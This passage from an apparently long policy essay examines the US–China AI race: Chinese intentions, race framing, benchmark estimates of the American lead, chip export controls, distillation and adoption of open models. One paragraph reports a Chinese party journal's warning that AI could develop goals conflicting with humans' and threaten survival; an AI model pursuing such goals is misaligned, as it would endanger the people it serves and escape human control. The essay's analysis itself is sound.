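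State support is large too. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, cite a plan by the state-controlled Bank of China to invest 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in AI and robotics. They also cite reports that Beijing has warned AI leaders against traveling to the United States, for fear that they might give away secrets or be detained there and used as leverage. The government has also run a national semiconductor fund since 2014, and added a third round of 344 billion yuan in 2024. Chips go into phones, cars and missiles as well as data centers, so the fund is better evidence that Beijing wants self-sufficiency than that it wants AGI.

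The military evidence is more straightforward. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, note that China is already integrating AI into air defense and using language models in influence operations. None of these uses requires AGI. But if the race is the one Pete Hegseth describes, won by the armed forces that adopt AI fastest, the two countries do seem to have the same goal.

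The State Council's 2017 plan is also more competitive than critics of the race framing tend to suggest. Besides setting the 2030 deadline, it describes AI as a new focus of international competition and calls for China to build a first-mover advantage. It was written before race framing was common in Washington.

The newest signs come from November 2026. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals that conflict with people's and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Chinese developers have also begun to talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems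 help build better AI systems, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but don't yet believe in superintelligence, although Wu's speech is a counterexample.

In 2025, critics of the race framing could say that Beijing's advisers thought AGI was far away. The *Qiushi* article weakens that argument, though it may express only the journal's view and doesn't call for slowing down. If China's leaders come to believe in an intelligence explosion, they might hurry to start one or try to prevent anyone from doing so.

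### What public documents can't reveal

Chinese planning documents are instructions to officials. The Ideas Letter explains that every official's career depends heavily on meeting measurable targets set from above. AI+ is therefore a good guide to what thousands of local administrators will be doing until 2030. It would be a poor guide to a secret program, since public documents can leave such programs out, as American budget documents did with the atomic bomb in 1943.

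However, a secret AGI program on the scale of the largest American laboratories would be hard to hide. It would need enormous amounts of electricity and most of China's best chips, and companies such as Alibaba would notice that they couldn't get those chips. The lack of visible evidence therefore counts strongly against a project of that size, but only weakly against a small one.

Statements by companies and leaders also may not reveal their real goals, because the speakers want something from their listeners. An entrepreneur may talk about AGI to attract researchers and about factories to please Beijing, which can ruin a company that displeases it. Bequelin recalls that regulators stopped the stock market listing of Jack Ma's Ant Group in 2020, and that Ma then largely disappeared from public view for five years. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by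 a single country", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. He may mean it, but the leader of the country in second place would benefit from saying it even if he didn't.

Surveys provide some evidence of Chinese views beyond official statements. In April 2024 Corvino and Li questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which train much of the Chinese elite. Half agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, and only 17 percent thought it could threaten the human race. These answers don't suggest that the students expect superintelligence to decide the fate of nations. However, they had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, which may have encouraged safe answers, and they took the survey before DeepSeek released R1 and long before the *Qiushi* article. The larger problem is that intentions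 change, and Xi himself may not know what China would do if an American company came close to superintelligence.

### How much of the race is an American invention?

Ó hÉigeartaigh starts from the observation that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that almost only people in the West promote the stronger forms of the race story, that many of them stand to profit from it, and that the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

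The claim that the Chinese state is not racing for the same goal holds up well if that goal is to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. AI+ contains no such goal, and the one cautious phrase in the Five-Year Plan falls far short of it. American commentators have described such a plan in detail and attributed it to Beijing.

The claim about companies has held up less well. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they have entered the race to AGI, though they have less money for it.

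Americans did not invent the technological rivalry, since Chinese leaders had been measuring their country against richer powers for generations before anyone in Washington mentioned AI. Bequelin traces the Chinese side of it to Kang Youwei, a late nineteenth-century reformer who blamed China's defeats on its lack of modern industry and weapons. In 1957 Mao promised to overtake Britain and catch up with the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't deny this history, and in The Wire China he and Loke call some competition over AI inevitable for now.

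Much of the support for his view comes from people who have worked with him. Liu and Loke have both co-written work with him, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his chapter. Bequelin and Chan provide more independent support, as does the Axios journalist Jim VandeHei, who doesn't object to the language of rivalry. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials as concentrating on state control and widespread use at home, much as Liu does, but still calls this "a much different war for AI supremacy". It seems a writer can accept evidence that China has different goals and still keep the race framing by adding a second kind of race.

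### How talk could start a race

Even if the race began as a fiction, American talk of one might have made it real by now. The Bennett School anthology says the race framing is powerful because it can become self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay on gwern.net, jokes that a race is easy to win when only one side is racing, and warns that the winner may create the contest it wanted to avoid.

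For that to happen, Chinese leaders must first treat American speeches as a guide to what Washington will do. They may not, because they know American politicians are talking to voters. They must then decide that an American lead would endanger China, and that the best protection is to reach AGI quickly rather than make more of their own chips or seek an agreement. Then they have to move money and people into that effort. Finally, Americans have to notice the change and take it as proof that they were right about the race.

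Chinese leaders could also skip some of these steps. Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that people who consider superintelligence a fantasy may still support many of the same measures to stay ahead in an important technology. Beijing might build huge data centers for ordinary reasons, and Americans who expected a race to AGI would take them as evidence of one.

Arbel and Tokson had this security dilemma in mind when they called the framing self-fulfilling. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models of conflict. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. Each knows that its own weapons are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too, so it sees the rival's arming in response as aggressive. Europe before 1914 is the usual example. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and takes concessions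 as a sign of weakness, as Hitler did in the 1930s. Threats make a spiral worse, but restraint encourages an expansionist state, so a government has to judge what its rival wants before it can choose between threats and restraint. China's public documents leave uncertain what China wants.

Most American advocates of racing rely on the deterrence model. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, notes that they commonly claim China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, softer language would gain nothing. But the evidence for their claim is no better than that for a spiral, since nobody has seen how Beijing would behave if Washington stopped talking about winning.

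Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when observers can't tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. Experts disagree about whether AI favors attackers, but it clearly makes preparations hard to tell apart, because the same data center can schedule hospital beds or search for weaknesses in a power grid. Since each government can learn so little from the other's hardware, it has more reason to listen to what the other says.

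### Reactions to words and to chip controls

Chinese scholars do say that race language matters. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in an essay that describing AI as a race makes policymakers on both sides read even precautionary measures as offensive moves. Xiao adds in *Beyond the AI Race* that leaders who propose cooperation then appear to be giving up an advantage. The argument closely matches Jervis's spiral, but Xiao gives no example of a Chinese decision that American language changed.

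Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The evidence is one anonymous remark, which Liu reports secondhand from Sacks, and the speaker probably wanted Americans to tone down their language. Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for international AI governance at the same conference, so the official line had not immediately turned against safety.

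The clearest case of Beijing reacting to a statement involves Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling China the H20, a weakened AI chip. Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the next month that some senior Chinese leaders found this insulting, and that regulators then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. The United States had loosened a restriction, so that restriction can't explain China's harder line. Beijing had other motives too, including fears about the chip's security and a wish to help Chinese chipmakers. By discouraging purchases, officials also turned down computing power, which no government would do if its only aim were to reach AGI first.

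China's reactions to American actions are much easier to document. In The Ideas Letter, Bequelin describes how the Gulf War of 1991 showed Chinese commanders that they were decades behind, after which the leadership ordered the army to prepare for high-tech warfare. An American spy plane that made a forced landing on Hainan Island in 2001 revealed how well the United States could exploit China's signals. In 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of American surveillance. Bequelin credits these shocks, in which American slogans played little part, with speeding up China's push for technological independence, including its own satellite navigation system.

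The chip controls of October 2022 fit this pattern. When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, a popular Chinese post celebrated it as proof that containment had failed. The controls can't have caused the drive for Chinese chips, since the state's chip fund was already eight years old when they began, but they gave Beijing a strong reason to spend more on it. The fund's 2024 round was about as large as its first two combined. The chip shortage also pushed developers toward smaller, cheaper models. The controls thus made China work harder on semiconductors without necessarily making it race for AGI.

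Separating words from actions in this way understates the framing's effect, because the words helped produce the export controls. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, links the controls' origins to the story that whoever reaches AGI first wins. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the controls by saying that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible". Chinese officials who read that and then saw their country lose access to Nvidia's best chips had good reason to take later American talk of winning seriously.

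There is little evidence that speeches alone have changed Chinese policy, and it consists mainly of the Lutnick episode. The evidence is much stronger for an indirect effect, in which race framing leads to American measures and China responds to them.

### The missile gap

Americans have been through something similar. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, politicians and journalists began to warn of a "missile gap". American intelligence agencies estimated in 1958 that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. Senator John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in his 1960 presidential campaign.

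The missile gap didn't exist. By September 1961, the agencies had used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and historians now think the real number was about four. The United States had dozens. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters that February that there was no gap in the Soviets' favor. The administration built 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway.

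In October 1961 the Pentagon announced how far ahead of the Soviet Union the United States was, and a year later Nikita Khrushchev was putting missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range ones. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviets built intercontinental missiles so fast that by about 1970 they had more than the Americans. A false alarm had contributed to an American build-up, and the Soviet response eventually produced something like the threat Kennedy had described. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in today's lobbying by technology companies. They compare it with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

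The comparison supports the indirect version of the self-fulfilling argument. Soviet planners were responding to Minuteman missiles and their humiliation in Cuba, and campaign speeches mattered mostly because they had helped make the missiles popular. Even this indirect effect is uncertain, because Soviet generals wanted a large missile force regardless, and the United States would have built hundreds of missiles without Kennedy's campaign.

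The comparison fails in other respects. Khrushchev encouraged the alarm by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, whereas Beijing has never claimed to be ahead in a race to AGI. The 1958 estimate was wrong by a factor of about a hundred, and nobody would say the belief that Chinese models are close behind American ones is that far off. Both superpowers plainly wanted missiles, so the only question was how many the Soviets had, which analysts could answer by counting launch pads in photographs. Analysts can roughly estimate a Chinese data center's computing power from a photograph, but they can't tell whether engineers are using it to train an AGI or to run a shopping app.

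## Has the American lead over Chinese AI grown or shrunk?

Keeping ahead of China is the most concrete goal of the race framing, and progress is easier to check than a missile gap because companies in both countries release their models and anyone can give them the same tests. Testers still disagree about the size of the lead. In July 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model named Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a US lead of six to 12 months might have disappeared. On October 5, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3 percent, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Less than two months later, the best American model scored 65 on a widely used index and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions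 are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### Measuring a lead in months and in points

A lead in points is the difference between an American and a Chinese model's scores on the same benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. A lead in months is how much earlier an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. If a Chinese model released in June matches an American one from the previous December, the lead is six months.

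The American lead in points and the lead in months can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Suppose a Chinese model is 6 points behind while American models improve by 6 points a year, which puts it 12 months behind. If American progress then speeds up to 14 points a year and the Chinese model slips to 8 points behind, the lead in months shrinks to about seven (8 ÷ 14 of a year).

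Companies release models every few weeks or months, and two models rarely get the same score, so comparing a Chinese model with the nearest American one above or below it gives a somewhat inaccurate estimate of the lead. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

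The lead can also be estimated as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present score. In June 2026, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model, in early 2027. The head of Z.ai (the name Zhipu now uses) replied that it wouldn't take that long, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Both forecasts depend on what happens to the two countries' companies in the meantime.

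### What the tests have found

Most of the careful estimates of how many months the US is ahead come from Epoch AI and two government bodies, the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI (2026)) and then its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). UK AISI's estimate for cybersecurity tasks appears in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

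| Source | Models compared | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and best Chinese | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and best open-weight, from any country | From January 2026 | 4 months and 8 points on average |
| CAISI | American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | American models and GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
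| UK AISI, in NDTV | Closed models and two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's four-month figure describes open-weight models, which include some of OpenAI's but not Alibaba's Qwen 4, which is closed. The figure is a fair guide to China's position because the best open-weight model of late 2026 was Chinese, but it would change if an American company released a better open-weight model, even if nothing had changed in China.

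The same figure shows how much the gap in months can differ from what the gap in points implies. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should equal about seven months, but Epoch measures four. This is probably because progress comes in jumps. The closed model that first passed a given score may have beaten it by several points, so a follower released in late summer can match the best model of early spring and still be far below the newest one.

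CAISI scores models with a method that psychologists developed for school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. The method assumes that a model's probability of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and it estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI sets the scale so that every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

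In DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models that were two months old, while CAISI found it closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference comes from the choice of tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen.

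The very small gaps in the news probably have similar causes. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3 percent comes from the benchmark LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Its analyst had measured a gap of about 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May, so Chinese models clearly improved on that test, though only three of its top 15 models were Chinese. Nobody can convert a 3 percent gap in scores into months without knowing how fast the leaders were improving on the test.

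Kimi K3 also looked much stronger on some tests than on others. It overtook the American models to take first place on Arena's coding leaderboard, where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into an index, ranked it third in the world in July, though new American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). American models kept their lead on harder tests of hacking ability. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5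 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten tries.

CAISI has a stake in the answer. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Howard Lutnick, the head of its parent department, announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's chart for V4 Pro shows a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis found a steady one. However, two months later CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind, which was less flattering to the administration, and the British estimates fall in a similar range.

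The American lead seems to have grown during 2025, measured in points on Epoch's index. DeepSeek's R1 was about 3 points below OpenAI's o1 on its release in January, and DeepSeek's V3.2 was about 9 points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro in December. Each score is uncertain by roughly 2 points or more. The lead then shrank in the first half of 2026. UK AISI estimated it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months by the summer of 2026. It has probably widened a little since, but the American and Chinese scores of 65 and 47 that Tom's Hardware reports overstate the change, because Artificial Analysis had just altered its index in ways that hurt Chinese models.

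All of these estimates count from the day a model goes on sale. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so it adds two months to the lead. So the United States has been ahead by between six and nine months for most of the period since 2023, and every model at the top of Epoch's index from 2023 to 2025 was American. The United States has stayed ahead, but for anyone who wanted Jake Sullivan's "as large a lead as possible", the lead is rather small considering how much more money American companies spend.

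### The chip rules since October 2022

Export controls are the measure most directly aimed at the lead. In October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licenses for selling China any chip above certain limits on computing power and on the speed at which chips exchange data, as well as the machines for making such chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI, responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections to stay within the limits. The administration restricted those chips too a year later, and Nvidia then introduced the much weaker H20. In December 2024 the government extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that an AI chip needs to keep its processors busy.

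President Trump stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. That December he announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, if the U.S. government received a quarter of the revenue. According to Hindustan Times, China has since in effect blocked imports of the H200 so that its companies will buy Chinese chips, and a large number of H200s are said to be sitting in Hong Kong.

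On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power abroad. These companies had been training models in data centers outside China, mostly in Southeast Asia, where the chips were legal. Under the new rule, suppliers need a license to send chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* considers the rule a landmark but doubts that the department will enforce it. Oddly, the rule doesn't yet cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

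### Slowed by the controls, or spurred on

Chinese developers say the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow down. Alibaba's Eddie Wu has said that his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Lau had little to gain by telling people who value Tencent's shares that its models would be late, although a manager may blame Washington for delays that have other causes.

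How Chinese companies get their chips is better evidence, because it shows what they will pay and risk to obtain American ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that nearly a quarter of China's computing power for AI comes from chips rented abroad and another fifth from smuggled ones. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of the total, but a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, because they sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese companies. The companies could only have rented or smuggled those chips. If DePue is right, the controls had leaked badly before November 2026, and the American lead of the past few years reflects a weak version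 of the policy.

Critics of the controls reply that Chinese engineers learned to use computing power more efficiently because it was scarce. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which R1 was built, on about 2,000 H800 chips, and wrote code to compensate for the slow connections between them. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea attributes China's recent gains partly to researchers who adapt their models to Chinese hardware, and thinks the gains cast doubt on whether American supremacy can last.

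Efficient methods found in one country can also help its rivals. Chinese companies publish much of their work, and an American laboratory that adopts one of their methods can use it on many more chips. ChinaTalk cites an argument by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that there is no particular reason to expect laboratories with little computing power to make such discoveries faster than laboratories with a lot, which can run more experiments.

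The effect on China's own chipmakers may matter more in the long run, but they remain far behind. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion operations a second at the lowest precision AI models commonly use, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 50 quadrillion. Huawei's chip also has half as much memory. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun to produce a kind of high-bandwidth memory South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of that output works. Even so, DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's, which it would have less reason to do if it could buy Rubin chips.

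The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI so far and may strengthen it later. Epoch's comparison begins in 2023, a few months after the first controls, so it can't be used to compare the lead before and after them. The November rule also can't explain the American advantage at the end of that month, because the models compared must have finished training before the rule took effect.

### Learning from American models

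Chinese companies may also have closed part of the gap through distillation, which copies a model by training another on its answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes distillation as normal practice when the model's owner agrees. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it.

American companies and government agencies accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models in secret and against the owners' rules. In February 2026, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Google published similar findings. ChinaTalk attributes a later campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. On September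 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency formally made the same accusation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

The records belong to the companies making the accusations, which compete with those they accuse. Anthropic also wants tight export controls, and credits them, along with American and allied innovation, for the democracies' lead in computing power. Still, it would be surprising if all three companies and three government agencies were entirely wrong. The number of exchanges shows that somebody was collecting answers, but gives little indication of how much the resulting models improved.

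IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation reduces the lead by about six and a half months. The remaining six and a half months is close to the seven Epoch measured, which gives the estimate some support, but it relies on a few results, such as DeepSeek's experiments in training small models on R1's answers.

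Distillation is only one way Chinese developers follow American ones. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. The second group also includes smuggled chips, purchased training environments and espionage. Some of the help is hard to prevent, as when DeepSeek learned from o1 that reasoning models worked. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public.

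American companies have begun to defend themselves against distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and using software that flags suspicious customers. Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90 to 99 percent drop in the data that distillers can harvest. OpenAI says its own testers, who used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts, now succeed in less than 1 percent. If IFP is right about distillation and these defenses hold, the lead should widen by several months during 2027. But the defenses may not hold, because a model that writes software for a customer has to show its actions even when it hides its reasoning. A Chinese company can learn from those actions and run the code to see whether it works.

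### How much of the lead comes from the race framing?

The largest sources of the American lead did not depend on talk of a race with China. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in the year that Stanford's latest index covers, and most hoped to make money. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry. They would also try to stop distillation, as any company would if a competitor were copying its product.

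Export controls are a better candidate, since Sullivan justified them by the size of the lead. But the official reasons the Commerce Department gave in 2022 were nuclear weapons, military modernization and the surveillance of Chinese citizens, all of which would worry a government that didn't see AI as a race. Such a government might have tried to bar only military buyers. But because military and civilian buyers use the same chips, it couldn't have told them apart, and might have ended up banning sales to the whole country anyway.

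The November rule had been ready for some time before the Commerce Department issued it. Washington's policy community had asked for it all year, while the president talked constantly about winning, but the department acted only after a scandal over the alleged diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. In *Chips, spies and a lame duck*, an interview by thinkbigpicture, the podcaster Kaiser Kuo says that many people in China suspect American hawks of arranging the scandal to help win the race. He offers no evidence for that. The simpler reading is that the scandal led the department to issue the rule, which years of talk about a race had failed to do.

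The race framing has also worked against export controls. Lutnick's "addicted" remark about the H20 was also an argument about winning, if winning means gaining market share. If Beijing had let its companies buy all the H20s and H200s they wanted, the framing would have helped shrink the American lead in capability.

A rough calculation suggests how much export controls add to the American lead. IFP estimates that 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling counts equally, each is worth about three and a quarter months. Without the controls, Chinese companies would still have had less money. In projections collected by Heffernan, the large American companies outspend the Chinese ones about 7.5 times over in 2026. If both sides could buy the same chips at the same prices, that advantage would be worth about nine and a half months. Distillation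 would halve this to a little under five months, compared with six and a half with the controls.

By this estimate, the controls account for about two months of the present lead. The figure could be higher, because Chinese companies would probably spend more if they could buy better chips, or because one year's spending is a poor guide to how many chips a company already owns. It could also be lower if Chinese developers would have worked less hard on efficiency without the controls. The race framing explains only part of those two months, since there was a military case for the controls without it.

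Officials have drawn the same conclusion whether the lead looked large or small. In 2025 Lutnick took DeepSeek's poor showing as a success for Trump's AI policy and a reason to continue it. When Kimi K3 did well in July 2026, David Sacks argued that the United States couldn't risk slowing its companies down with excessive regulation.

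## Whose AI is the rest of the world adopting?

A country can build the world's best AI models and gain little from them if few of its companies use them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding developed this idea into a theory of national power in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Economists call electricity, computers and AI general-purpose technologies because almost every industry can use them. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he argues that technologies have a major effect only when they spread to the people who could use them. The country that adopts a technology throughout its economy gains the most, even if somebody else invented it.

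One of Ding's examples is Britain during the Industrial Revolution. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he says Britain industrialized faster than France and the Netherlands because iron machinery gradually spread through its whole economy. Histories of the period tend to concentrate on cotton instead.

Ding's theory favors the United States. He told The Wire China that America is better than China at spreading important technologies and that political leaders are worrying about the wrong things. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that assessments of China's rise give too much weight to new inventions. The prediction may be becoming outdated. In *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, an episode of the Sinica podcast, Ding is asked whether China's big technology companies and its enthusiasm for open source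 are closing the gap. The adoption targets in Beijing's AI+ program also address China's weakness in spreading technology. The theory could also fail for AI in particular, because if AI systems begin to speed up their own development, the first country to have them might pull ahead before slower adoption elsewhere had time to matter.

Ding writes about adoption at home. Britain grew rich by using machines in its own factories, but it doesn't follow that it would have gained as much by persuading foreigners to use them. American officials and companies make a separate claim about exports. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in May 2025 that the race would depend most on "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world" (quoted in Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider*, 2025). Microsoft sells cloud services abroad, but there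 is a case for his view. Foreign customers help pay for the next generation of chips and models, and they find it costly to switch once they have written software for one supplier's chips. The supplier's government can also gain influence over these customers by threatening to cut them off, though such threats give them a reason to buy elsewhere.

### Counting downloads, tokens and chips

Most public data on adoption comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators. It counted each user at most once a day. It excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses. Four of the paper's nine authors work for Hugging Face.

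For *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 text models until March 2026 and counted every request for a model's files. They also counted derivatives, which are models made by training an existing one further, and used data from OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests to many models and measures the traffic in tokens, the word fragments for which AI companies charge. Lambert and Brand campaign for more investment in American open models, and a large Chinese lead helps their case.

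| Measure | Source | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of all kinds of models | Longpre and colleagues | 2020 to 2025 | US 27.5%, China 6.3% |
| Downloads of models created in the past year | Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | China 17.1%, US 15.8% |
| Total downloads of leading text models | Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | China 1.15 billion, US 723 million, Europe 163 million |
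| New derivatives of those models | Lambert and Brand | February 2026 | China 70%, Europe 4% |
| Tokens from open models on OpenRouter | Lambert and Brand | January 2026 | China 72.7% |

China overtook the United States in both studies, but the size of its lead depends on the method. The Longpre study includes models from unaffiliated individuals and international online groups, many of whom repackage other people's work. These models accounted for more than half of the recent downloads. Lambert and Brand count only models from established developers.

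Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models. Without Qwen, China would have about 208 million downloads, compared with about 247 million for the United States without Meta's Llama, its most popular family. Many of the Qwen downloads are of very small models, which run on a laptop and which automated tests download repeatedly. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models of six other organizations combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

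The gap may also be overstated because Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from their data up to July 2025 but not from the later data. China's lead grew from 23 million downloads to 428 million after the filtering stopped, so spikes may explain some of the growth. The figures for derivatives are better evidence of real use, since somebody has to choose a model and train it. China's share of new derivatives rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026. This measure still includes trivial projects, because a derivative needs only six downloads to count.

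OpenRouter's data is useful because developers pay for most of what they use, but the company itself reports the data, and covers only the ten most popular open models each month. Longpre and colleagues didn't use OpenRouter because its range of users and models is limited and its figures overrepresent models that developers can't easily get elsewhere. Its rankings also change quickly. Meta had 37 percent of open-model traffic in January 2025 and none a year later, when the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi had 27 percent. Developers who can switch models this easily haven't become dependent on any of them.

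All of these measures leave out closed models, which are the main product of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a Brazilian bank that pays for Claude doesn't appear in the table. The table does include downloads by Americans, so a student in Ohio who downloads Qwen adds to China's total. The data supports the claim that Chinese companies lead in open models, but it doesn't show whose AI most of the world uses.

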